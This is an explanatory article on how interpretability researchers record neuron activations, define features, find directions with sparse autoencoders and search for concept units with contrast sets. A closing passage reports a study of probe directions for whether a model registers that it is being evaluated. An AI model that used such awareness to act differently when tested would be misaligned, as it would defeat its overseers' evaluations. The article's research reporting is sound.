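# Neurons, activations and features: how interpretability researchers identify and label a concept-like pattern in a neural network

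## Neurons and activations: what a researcher can record

A neural network is a computer program that consists mostly of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, but nobody records what each weight is for. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work this out afterwards. One of its basic jobs is to find and name a pattern in the network's internal activity that tracks a concept, such as the east coast of the United States. Researchers call a named pattern like this a feature, though they disagree about exactly what the word should cover.

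Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares interpreting a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program. The weights correspond to the program's instructions, and the numbers the network produces as it runs correspond to the contents of the computer's memory. An engineer who has only the compiled program sees no variable names and has to work out what each memory location holds. Similarly, interpretability researchers can record every number in the network exactly, but raw lists of these numbers are opaque to a human reader, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

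### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of similar layers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sentence "They drove along the east coast." might become seven tokens, counting the full stop. For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers called an embedding. The embedding is the starting value of that token's residual stream, a vector to which every layer adds its output.

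Each layer adds to the vector twice. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, so that the vector at "coast" can come to reflect the "east" before it. Then a block called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) does further computation on each token's vector separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the whole process as a running sum:

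r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here r(i) is the residual stream after layer i, a(i) is the attention output and m(i) is the MLP output. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each token into a score for every token that could come next.

The neurons are inside the MLP. This block takes in the residual stream vector, computes a longer list of numbers from it, and combines those into a vector that it adds back to the stream. Each number in the list is the output of one neuron, and is called that neuron's activation for the token. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that researchers often study, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all, according to *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The seven tokens of the example sentence therefore produce about 3.2 million activations.

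Attention in these models covers only the current word and the words before it. In "They drove along the east", the activations at "east" are the same whether the next word is "coast" or "wind". No neuron can distinguish "east coast" from "east wind" until the model reaches the second word, so a researcher looking for that distinction has to record activations at that word or later.

### A simple neuron, worked through

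The simplest kind of neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and replaces any negative total with zero:

activation = max(0, w·x + b)

The symbol w·x stands for the weighted sum. For example, a neuron with three inputs might have weights w = (0.5, −1, 0.75) and bias b = −0.5. For the input x = (1, 0, 2), w·x + b = 0.5 + 0 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the activation is 1.5. For the input x = (0, 2, 0.5), w·x + b = 0 − 2 + 0.375 − 0.5 = −2.125, so the activation is 0. The second result is negative mainly because the largest input value, 2, is multiplied by the only negative weight.

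The bias sets how large the weighted sum of the inputs must be before the neuron produces any output. Benson (2026), in *Embedding boolean circuits in a neural network*, gives an example with two inputs, A and B, that are always 0 or 1. With both weights at 1 and a bias of −0.5, the total is positive if at least one input is 1, so the neuron computes "or". Lowering the bias to −1.5 without changing the weights makes the total positive only if both inputs are 1, so the neuron computes "and".

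In practice, the computer calculates the activations of a whole layer at once. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) shows this with a toy layer of three neurons, where each neuron's weights form one row of a table. One input produces the activations 0.67, 1.57 and 0. A list like this, with one entry for each neuron in the layer, is called an activation vector.

### Gated neurons

Most current language models use a more complicated neuron. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, examined twelve open models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, and all twelve had gated neurons. A gated neuron weighs the same input x, a rescaled copy of the residual stream, in two different ways and multiplies the results:

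activation = Swish(g·x) × (u·x)

The weights g form the gate and the weights u form the linear input. Swish is a smoothed version of the max(0, ...) rule: Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). It is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. (The Gemma models use a slightly different smooth curve.)

Suppose the gate sum g·x is 2, which Swish turns into about 1.76. The activation is then 5.28 if the input sum u·x is 3, and −5.28 if it is −3. So an open gate allows strong activations of either sign, whereas the simple neuron could only output zero or more. If the gate sum is −4 instead, Swish gives about −0.07, and an input sum of 3 yields an activation of only −0.22. The gate is nearly shut, but a little still gets through, with its sign reversed.

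Each neuron has one fixed output vector. For each token, the neuron multiplies this vector by its activation, which can vary in size and sign, and adds the result to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. If the output vector begins (2, 0, −1), an activation of 1.5 adds (3, 0, −1.5), and an activation of −1.5 adds (−3, 0, 1.5).

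A neuron is therefore active when its activation is negative as well as when it is positive. Choi and colleagues found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had its highest activations on text about the eastern Sierra and the east coast, and its lowest on text about Puget Sound and the Pacific Northwest. So they described the positive and negative sides of every neuron separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the same model that promotes the next token "John" when its activation is negative, which adds the reverse of its output vector. It does this for both the author of the fourth Gospel and John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool.

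The two sums inside the neuron can matter as well as their product. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and examined one neuron in the last layer, whose output vector corresponds to the word "again". For 67.7% of tokens, its gate sum was positive and its input sum negative, so the activation was negative. The strongest of these activations tended to come before adverbs such as "meanwhile" and "instead". For another 17%, both sums were negative, so the activation was positive. The largest of these activations often fell where "again" was a likely next word, for example after "once". They never exceeded 1.58, while the neuron's activations overall ranged from −5.12 to 3.48, so a researcher who saved only the strongest activations would have missed them.

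Kong, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, found that negative sums matter in more than one neuron. They selected a small set of neurons and set only the negative sums to zero. The model's performance on grammar tests fell sharply. The same treatment of many more neurons outside that set left its performance largely intact.

### When a neuron fires

Researchers say that a neuron fires when its activation goes beyond some threshold. The network has no such threshold of its own. A gated neuron's output varies continuously and, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) notes of the most common gate, the response keeps growing roughly in proportion as the gate sum rises. There is no ceiling that would mark a neuron as fully on. Somebody has to pick a number, and the choice affects what the neuron appears to be about. Here are invented activations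 for the example sentence:

| Token | They | drove | along | the | east | coast | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 0.2 |

At a threshold of 0, the neuron fires on every token. At 1, it fires on "east" and "coast", and at 2, only on "coast".

Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, describes a real neuron that activates strongly on the Titanic and weakly on sea voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. Whether it counts as a Titanic neuron or a neuron for something broader depends partly on the activation threshold the researcher chooses.

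A fixed threshold, such as Benson's 1, is hard to carry over from one neuron to another because neurons differ in their typical range, so many researchers use percentiles instead. Feucht and Bau describe work on image models that looked at the regions where a unit's activation was in its top 1%. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which covers both signs. A drawback of percentiles is that a neuron with a top-1% threshold fires on one token in a hundred, whatever it responds to. If its concept occurs on one token in 100,000, at most one firing in a thousand can involve the concept.

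Tigges and colleagues have evidence for leaving out weak activations. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero on each token in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. The same cut may raise loss more in other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that the share of neurons that had to be kept to limit the rise in loss to 2.9% varied widely. In the Gemma 3 family it ranged from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, compared with about 8% in the Qwen model. Choi and colleagues also report that some of the behaviour they wanted to explain depended on activations well below the top. A high threshold is a reasonable place to start, but a label based on it describes the neuron's strong activations and may not hold for the rest.

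### Directions: several neurons at once

A concept may show up across several neurons rather than in any single one. Researchers describe such a pattern precisely with a direction, which is a fixed set of weights over many neurons. The direction's activation is the weighted sum of those neurons' activations.

With three neurons, one possible direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8). If the neurons' activations on some token are (2, 0, 1), the direction's activation is 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2.0. If they are (0, 5, 0.5) on another token, it is only 0.4, because the direction gives no weight to the second neuron. With a threshold of 1.5, the direction fires on the first token and not on the second. A single neuron is also a direction, so the second neuron is (0, 1, 0). *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes each feature in this way, as a vector over the neurons.

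The definition is slightly looser than the everyday sense of "together". Activations of (3.5, 0, 0) give the direction an activation of 2.1, so it fires even though the third neuron is inactive. Benson's "and" neuron avoids this only because its inputs can never exceed 1, a limit that real activations don't have. A researcher who uses "together" to mean that every neuron in the set is active has to check each one against its own threshold.

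The residual stream also has directions, but its individual entries are less promising to study than neurons. Olah attributes this to the nonlinear step in an MLP (the max or the Swish), which acts on each neuron separately and so encourages the network to align meaningful quantities with single neurons. No such step acts on individual entries of the residual stream. In a test of subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that could account for the model's choice of verb. The set was about 100 times smaller when they counted neurons than when they counted entries of the MLP's output vector.

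### What a recording contains

A recording is a table of numbers for each layer, with a row for every token and a column for every unit. The researcher chooses the text, the layer, the token positions and where in the layer to record, such as at the neurons or in the residual stream after the MLP has added its output. The same neuron at two tokens gives two measurements, which Arora and colleagues treat as separate objects in their analysis.

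These tables get large quickly. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes recording the residual stream at a single layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights, over 3 billion tokens. The result took up about 33 terabytes after compression. Much of the engineering went into tracking which row belonged to which token, because the fast software used to run such models splits long texts and merges unrelated ones. Researchers who want to cover every neuron in every layer usually store only a summary. For each neuron and each combination of signs, Gerstner and Schütze stored how often the combination occurred, the average values and the 16 most extreme examples.

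Some entries in the table can be missing. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small MLPs and sends each token through only a few of them. The neurons in the other MLPs compute nothing for that token, so their entries are blank. A researcher who fills in zeros will make those neurons look more selective than the evidence warrants.

A neuron in a brain responds somewhat differently each time an animal sees the same picture, so neuroscientists repeat the presentation and average the responses. A trained language model normally has no such noise, so the formulas above give the same activations every time for the same weights and tokens. Chatbots vary their answers because the software chooses randomly among possible next tokens after the activations for the current token are complete.

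The exception is rounding, because computers store these numbers with limited precision and the order of the additions can change the last digits, for instance when the same text runs alongside a different batch of other texts. The effect is usually negligible, but it can grow when a researcher interferes with the network. The *Neuron Persona Library* (2026) pushed each of the 442,368 neurons of the model Qwen3-8B up and down in turn and asked the model "Who are you?", always taking the top-scoring next token to avoid random sampling. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when only the batch changed. In ordinary recording, though, running the same sentence again adds no new information, so a repeated trial has to vary something in the text.

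## What counts as a feature

A researcher can use a recording to compute the activation of any neuron or direction on any token, but whether that neuron or direction counts as a feature depends on how the researcher defines the word. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and parts of circuits (sets of connected components that together carry out a task) among the things that papers call features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a satisfying formal definition as elusive, even though the field's most popular methods are designed to find features.

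Part of the trouble is that "feature" is ambiguous. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers sometimes use the word for a part of the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the part of the network the vehicle of a representation, and the property it stands for the content. If a language model represents sarcasm, for example, sarcasm is the content, and the vehicle could be one neuron or fifty.

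### Four definitions and their hard cases

Some researchers define a feature as a property of the input that people can name. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe features as interpretable properties of the input that the model computes. This excludes the countless properties of any text that no network tracks. But requiring features to be interpretable causes a problem in the case of modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which nine hours after eight o'clock is five o'clock. Sharkey and colleagues recall a small transformer that learned to do this with a Fourier transform, which turns numbers into waves. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect, so the network was already using properties that nobody could have named. A definition that requires a name therefore depends on what researchers know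 as well as on the network.

Others define a feature as a direction in activation space. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) requires the direction to correspond to an interpretable concept. Bricken and colleagues use the word for a basic set of meaningful directions from which more complex ones can be built. These conditions are necessary because any list of weights is a direction, and a list chosen at random will usually mean nothing. The days of the week are hard to fit into this definition because some models seem to need two directions at once to represent them.

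A more demanding definition treats a feature as a unit of the network's computation, like a variable in a program. This rules out a direction that tracks a concept but doesn't affect what the network does later. The definition also assumes that there is one correct way to divide the network's computation into variables. Suppose a model sorts American towns into the east coast, the west coast, the eastern interior and the western interior. It could compute two variables, "coastal" and "eastern", and combine them, or it could have four variables, one for each region. Both accounts predict the same answer for every town, and in a large network the weights may not clearly support either.

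In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tentatively prefer a fourth definition, in which a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. This definition includes properties that nobody can name yet. But a researcher can't check it by examining the network at hand, because it concerns a larger network that may not exist. There is also no guarantee that a larger network would have cleaner neurons, as the calculation by Bricken and colleagues below shows.

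*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas, defining a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and causally affects how the concept shows up in the model's behaviour. Directions and circles both qualify. This definition is the most useful for judging a label because it requires evidence that the pattern tracks the concept and that changing the pattern changes what the network does.

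Several neighbouring terms are easy to confuse with "feature". The examples here are invented.

| Term | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | A unit of information that can recur in different texts | The east coast of the United States |
| Neuron | One hidden unit of a layer | Neuron 4,012 in layer 20 |
| Probe | A classifier that a researcher trains to detect a concept from activations | A weighted sum that separates east-coast texts from other texts |
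| Label | The words that someone attaches to a pattern | "Mentions of the US east coast" |
| Feature | A pattern that represents the concept in the network | A direction that tracks the east coast and affects what the model writes about it |

A concept is not the same as a word. Barez and colleagues use the example of "bank", which can mean either a financial institution or the side of a river. Researchers can also give a pattern the wrong label, which doesn't change the pattern itself.

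A probe is the hardest of these to tell from a feature, because a linear probe is a set of weights over units and therefore a direction. But researchers get that direction by choosing a concept and training the probe to find it. A successful probe therefore shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but the network may not use it.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Much of the research on features relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. The strong version covers every concept, and the weak version only some. Elhage and colleagues cite the well-known finding that, in word embeddings, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction.

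The hypothesis combines three assumptions that can fail separately:

- Features are one-dimensional, so that a single number gives a feature's value on each token.
- They can be read out linearly, meaning that a weighted sum of the activations recovers this number, at least approximately.
- They add up. Multiplying each feature's direction by its value and adding the results gives the whole activation vector.

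Adding up does not follow from the other two. Take a layer with two units, and let "coastal" be the direction (1, 0), "eastern" the direction (0, 1) and "east coast" the direction (0.6, 0.8). On some token the activation vector is (1.2, 1.6). The weighted sums are 1.2 for "coastal", 1.6 for "eastern" and 2.0 for "east coast". Each value is a single number, and later layers could use all three. One part of the network might depend on whether a town has a beach, for instance, and another might store facts about the east coast in particular. But the three contributions add up to (2.4, 3.2), twice the actual vector, because "coastal" and "eastern" together account for all of it, and so does "east coast" alone.

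The evidence supports the weak version of the hypothesis better than the strong one. Barez and colleagues cite the success of linear probes on many concepts, and experiments in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a single direction to its activations. They also list counterexamples, and conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings rather than a universal law. For Sharkey and colleagues, the core of the hypothesis is that adding vectors combines the concepts they represent, and that a longer vector means a more intense concept. They think the assumption that every feature is one-dimensional has been refuted.

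### Days of the week

The best-known evidence that some features are not one-dimensional comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found that the activations for the days of the week lie on a circle in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday, and that the months also form a circle.

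An idealised version shows why one number cannot represent the weekly cycle. If the days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). The direction (1, 0) gives Tuesday and Sunday the same activation, 0.62. Tilting the direction separates their activations but brings those of other days closer together, and no single line can put the days in weekly order and also keep Sunday next to Monday. Yet the direction (1, 0) with a threshold of 0.8 fires only on Monday, so a researcher who looked only at that direction could correctly label it "Monday" without noticing that the days form a circle.

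To distinguish a truly two-dimensional feature from a pair of one-dimensional ones, Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some choice of axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or parts that never occur together, such as dog breeds that each have their own axis. They found the weekday circle much less reducible than typical groups of directions, since a day's position along one axis restricts its position along the other. They also changed activations on these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found that the models relied on the circles for problems that involve counting forward from a given day.

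The circle is a counterexample only to the assumption that features are one-dimensional. Two weighted sums still give a day's position on the circle, and the circle's contribution can be added to those of other features. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in this sense, because each circle lies in a plane.

It is less clear whether the space between the days means anything. Engels and colleagues found that early times of day shifted the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next, which suggested a continuous ring. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They moved activations around the ring in equal steps at an early layer. The model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly in the gaps. Clock times shifted the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60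 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts about as large as those from clock times. In almost 33,000 excerpts of web text, the activations fell into seven clusters and left the gaps largely empty.

This makes the weekdays look more like seven separate states that share a plane than like points on a dial. A researcher could describe them as one two-dimensional feature or as seven overlapping one-dimensional ones. Treating them as a single circle explains how the model counts from one day to another, but the seven features are enough for someone who only wants to detect Mondays.

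### The neuron for cats and cars

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. This makes features harder to find than if each had its own neuron. The classic example, which Bricken and colleagues cite, is a neuron in the image-recognition network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They also describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages between a web browser and a server) and Korean text. Labeling the Inception neuron "cat face" would correctly describe many of its strongest activations, but not all of them.

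Sometimes a neuron looks polysemantic only because the researcher lacks the right concept. To someone who had never heard of mammals, a neuron that fired for bats and whales would seem to mix two unrelated animals. It is much harder to think of a concept that would unite the inputs of a neuron that fired for both Korean text and HTTP requests.

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. For example, two neurons could store three features (cats, cars and trees) as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero.

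| What is present | Activations of the two neurons | Readings for cats, cars, trees |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cats and cars | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Cats, cars and trees | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When only cats are present, the readings are perfect. When cats and cars are present, the readings identify the right two features, but at half strength. When all three are present, the features cancel out. The scheme therefore works as long as few features are active at once. Both neurons are polysemantic, because the first responds to all three features and the second responds to cars and trees. Larger layers can fit many more features this way, because a space with thousands of dimensions has far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions.

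Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions, such as 20 features into 5, and then reconstruct the list. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the most important few. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them in overlapping directions. A version without the step that sets negative values to zero never stored features in overlapping directions.

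These were toy networks, and superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues warn that polysemantic neurons are not proof of it, and cite work in which such neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for every feature. They also note recent findings that language models' neurons are more interpretable than the usual account implies.

### A mixed neuron without superposition

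Bricken and colleagues give a small calculation that shows how the two ideas differ. They consider a network with a single neuron that is either on or off. The input is A, B, C or D with equal probability, and each is followed by a different next token. The network's loss on an input is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct token.

If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's token with certainty and has a loss of 0 on that input. When the neuron is silent, the input could be B, C or D, so the best the network can do is give each of their tokens a probability of 1/3. The loss is then ln 3, and this happens three quarters of the time:

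average loss = ¼ × 0 + ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always has two possibilities left, whether the neuron is on or off. It gives each a probability of 1/2:

average loss = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The mixed neuron gives the lower loss, so training favours it. This is not superposition, because the neuron outputs the same value for A and for B, so no later layer could distinguish them. In the example with cats, cars and trees, a later layer could separate the three features that the two neurons mixed.

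The calculation grew out of a failed attempt to make neurons interpretable by preventing superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which very few neurons, in some cases only one, could be active at a time. This removed the superposition, but the neurons were still hard to interpret. The result also counts against defining a feature as whatever a larger network would give its own neuron. A larger network would have less need to overlap directions, but if it is trained to predict text, it may still do better with neurons that each respond to several features than with neurons that respond to only one.

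### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

If features are directions that don't line up with neurons, a researcher needs some way to find them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Bricken and colleagues write the goal as:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here x is an activation vector, b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, and fᵢ is that direction's activation on the given token. The set of directions is called the dictionary. Each fᵢ belongs to one unit of the autoencoder, and some papers, including *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), call these units features. Others call them latents, which avoids assuming that they represent anything.

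The autoencoder has two halves. The encoder computes each latent's activation with the same formula as a simple neuron, so it is never negative. The decoder multiplies the latents' activations by their directions and adds them up. Training adjusts both halves to reduce a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector x and the reconstruction x̂. The second adds a penalty for every active latent, scaled by the constant λ. This penalty pushes most activations to zero, which is what "sparse" refers to.

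The directions for "coastal" (1, 0), "eastern" (0, 1) and "east coast" (0.6, 0.8) can serve as a dictionary of three, with b set to zero. The vector (1.2, 1.6) then has two perfect reconstructions. "Coastal" at 1.2 and "eastern" at 1.6 together cost 2.8λ. "East coast" at 2 costs only 2λ, so training prefers it. An encoder that makes this choice is:

- f₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- f₂ = max(0, x₂ − 2x₁)
- f₃ = max(0, 2.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − 5)

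It activates a single latent for each of three vectors. For (1.2, 1.6) it gives 0, 0 and 2. For a purely coastal vector, (2, 0), it gives 2, 0 and 0, and for a purely eastern one, (0, 2), it gives 0, 2 and 0.

The penalty also pushes activations below the values that give the most accurate reconstruction. If λ is 0.1, the lowest loss for (1.2, 1.6) comes from setting "east coast" to 1.95 rather than 2, because the lower activation reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. Barez and colleagues call this shrinkage, and describe newer designs that avoid it. One drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations on each token, where the researcher chooses k.

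Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 directions, and they studied one with 4,096 in detail. Many of its latents were much easier to interpret than the transformer's neurons.

Dictionaries for larger models still miss a good deal of what those models use. Sharkey and colleagues report a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

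### Why dictionary size changes the features

The researcher chooses how many latents the dictionary has, and this choice affects which features it contains. A small dictionary may have one latent for cats, while a larger one may have separate latents for Siamese, Persian and Maine Coon cats. This is called feature splitting. Splitting can help, as when a latent that fired for every sense of "bank" divides into one for investment banks and one for river banks. Barez and colleagues note that it can also produce trivial latents that detect a single word in any context.

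The loss explains much of this. With only "coastal" and "eastern" available, the vector (1.2, 1.6) incurs a sparsity penalty of 2.8λ. A third latent for the combination reduces the penalty to 2λ, so an autoencoder with spare capacity lowers its loss by giving common combinations their own latents. Sharkey and colleagues point out that, in the extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for each piece of data, which would explain nothing.

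Splitting can also make a broad latent miss some of the text it should cover. In the three-latent example, "coastal" stays at zero on east-coast text. "A is for Absorption" describes the same problem in real dictionaries and calls it feature absorption. A latent for words starting with S, for example, may fail to fire on "short" because a latent for "short" fires instead. A researcher who labelled the broad latent from its strongest activations would have no reason to suspect the gap.

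One latent can't reproduce the weekday circle, so the autoencoder tends to break it up too, covering it with many latents that point in similar directions. Engels and colleagues found the circle by grouping similar directions and looking at what each group jointly reconstructed. Someone who examined the latents one at a time could easily have missed it.

Leask and colleagues tested whether the largest dictionaries contain a complete list of basic features. They moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and found that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a large dictionary. Many of these directions broke down into combinations of latents from a smaller dictionary, so they were not basic units. The researchers advise either looking for such units by other methods, or accepting that there may be none to find with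 SAEs and choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

An autoencoder's latents depend on its random starting weights as well as its size. According to Barez and colleagues, retraining the same autoencoder with different starting weights often reproduces fewer than half of its latents, although common and clear-cut ones tend to return. Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one true set of features. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without treating any of these levels as the only correct one, and interpretability researchers could do the same. This analogy does not rule out a unique set. But for now, researchers who make a claim about an SAE feature should say which dictionary it was found in.

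### The argument from firing to a feature

Suppose a researcher finds a pattern that fires on "coast" in "They drove along the east coast." and labels it "the east coast of the United States". To conclude that the pattern is a feature for this concept, the researcher needs four premises:

1. The pattern fires for the concept and for little else.
2. It does so across trials, which here means across different texts that express the concept.
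3. The wording of the label fits the pattern's activations better than rival wordings do.
4. The network uses the pattern to produce its output.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. The pattern might fire for every coast in the world, or only when someone is driving. "Places on or near Atlantic time" might describe its activations better than the proposed label. The pattern might also track the east coast perfectly without any later layer using it.

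The first three premises are enough if "feature" means only a nameable property that the activations track. They establish only a correlation, so the fourth is essential if "feature" means a unit of the network's computation.

Even all four together support only the claim that the pattern is one feature for the concept, possibly among several. Barez and colleagues make this point about how chatbots refuse certain requests. Researchers have found a single direction that can push a model towards or away from refusing, but the model may also represent refusal in ways that nobody has found.

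## Tracing which units fire for a word or phrase

All four premises concern a pattern that a researcher has already picked out. Finding one takes a search, because most of a model's neurons have nothing to do with any particular concept. The usual approach is to run two sets of texts through the model, one with the concept and one without it, and look for the units whose activations differ most. The steps are:

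1. Fix the concept. "Colorado" might mean the state, the river or just the word, and each would need different texts.
2. Write positive texts, which contain the concept, and vary everything else about them.
3. Write a contrast set of texts that resemble the positive ones but lack the concept.
4. Choose a layer and a token position.
5. Record the activation of every unit in that layer, at that position, for every text.
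6. Average each unit's activations over the positive texts, and separately over the contrast set.
7. Subtract the second average from the first.
8. Rank the units by the result.
9. Check the top units on texts held back from the ranking.

The last step is needed because, among thousands of neurons, some will separate a handful of sentences by luck.

### Three neurons and the word "Colorado"

This invented example has four sentences about Colorado and four from recipes. The researcher records the activations of three neurons at each full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence.

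| Sentence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow closed the road into Colorado. | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Her sister teaches in Colorado. | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| The company is based in Colorado. | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| It was freezing when we left Colorado. | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| **Average, Colorado** | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Chop two onions and a carrot. | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Whisk the eggs with the sugar. | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Leave the dough in the freezer. | 0 | 9 | 6 |
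| Serve the soup with fresh bread. | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| **Average, recipes** | 0.5 | 2.25 | 6.5 |
| **Difference** | 4.0 | 2.25 | 0 |

Neuron C has the same average activation on the Colorado sentences as on the recipes, so its activation doesn't indicate whether a sentence mentions Colorado. It may respond to full stops. A researcher who recorded only the Colorado sentences would have picked it, because it is the most active of the three neurons on them.

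Neuron B has the same average as A on the Colorado sentences, but it fires very strongly on two of them and not at all on the others. It also fires on one of the recipes. The three sentences that activate it all mention something cold, which is a better explanation than Colorado. B has a positive difference only because the researcher happened to include more mentions of cold in the positive texts than in the recipes. A researcher could quickly test this with new sentences, since B should not fire on "My cousin votes in Colorado." but should fire on "The lake froze last night."

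That leaves A, which is at 4 or more on every Colorado sentence and at 1 or less on every recipe.

### What the contrast set rules out

Neuron A separates the Colorado sentences from the recipe sentences, but the two sets differ in many ways. A could be responding to the mention of any place, any part of the United States or any state. A stricter contrast set repeats the four Colorado sentences with "Utah" in place of "Colorado". The next table gives the averages and adds a fourth neuron, D, which the researcher had passed over because A ranked higher.

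| Neuron | Colorado | Recipes | Utah | Colorado minus recipes | Colorado minus Utah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0 |
| B | 4.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 0 |
| C | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Neuron A ranks first when the researcher compares the Colorado texts with recipes. It drops out when the comparison texts are about Utah, because it responds equally to both states, and only D remains. The Colorado texts and the network are the same in both cases, so whether the researcher finds a candidate for "US state" or for "Colorado" depends only on the contrast set. The Utah sentences otherwise match the Colorado ones word for word, which also removes B, because both sets mention cold weather.

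Neither contrast is wrong. Someone looking for "US state" would be right to choose A, but would still need to test it on sentences about France or Ontario to check that it doesn't respond to places in general.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes the same dilemma, using the example of a feature for politicians. If the contrast set is other people's names, the search may find a unit for anything political, including "The Democratic Party". If it is random words, the search may find a unit for people, because few random words are about people. The best contrast set matches the positive texts in as many properties as possible, except the concept itself.

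Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much this choice matters in real models. The concept was whether a model registers that someone is testing it. Researchers look for a direction for this concept by subtracting average activations on ordinary prompts from those on prompts that announce an evaluation. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, wrapped them around identical tasks, and computed a direction for each of the 36 combinations. Directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For different pairs of wordings, the similarity was only 0.37.

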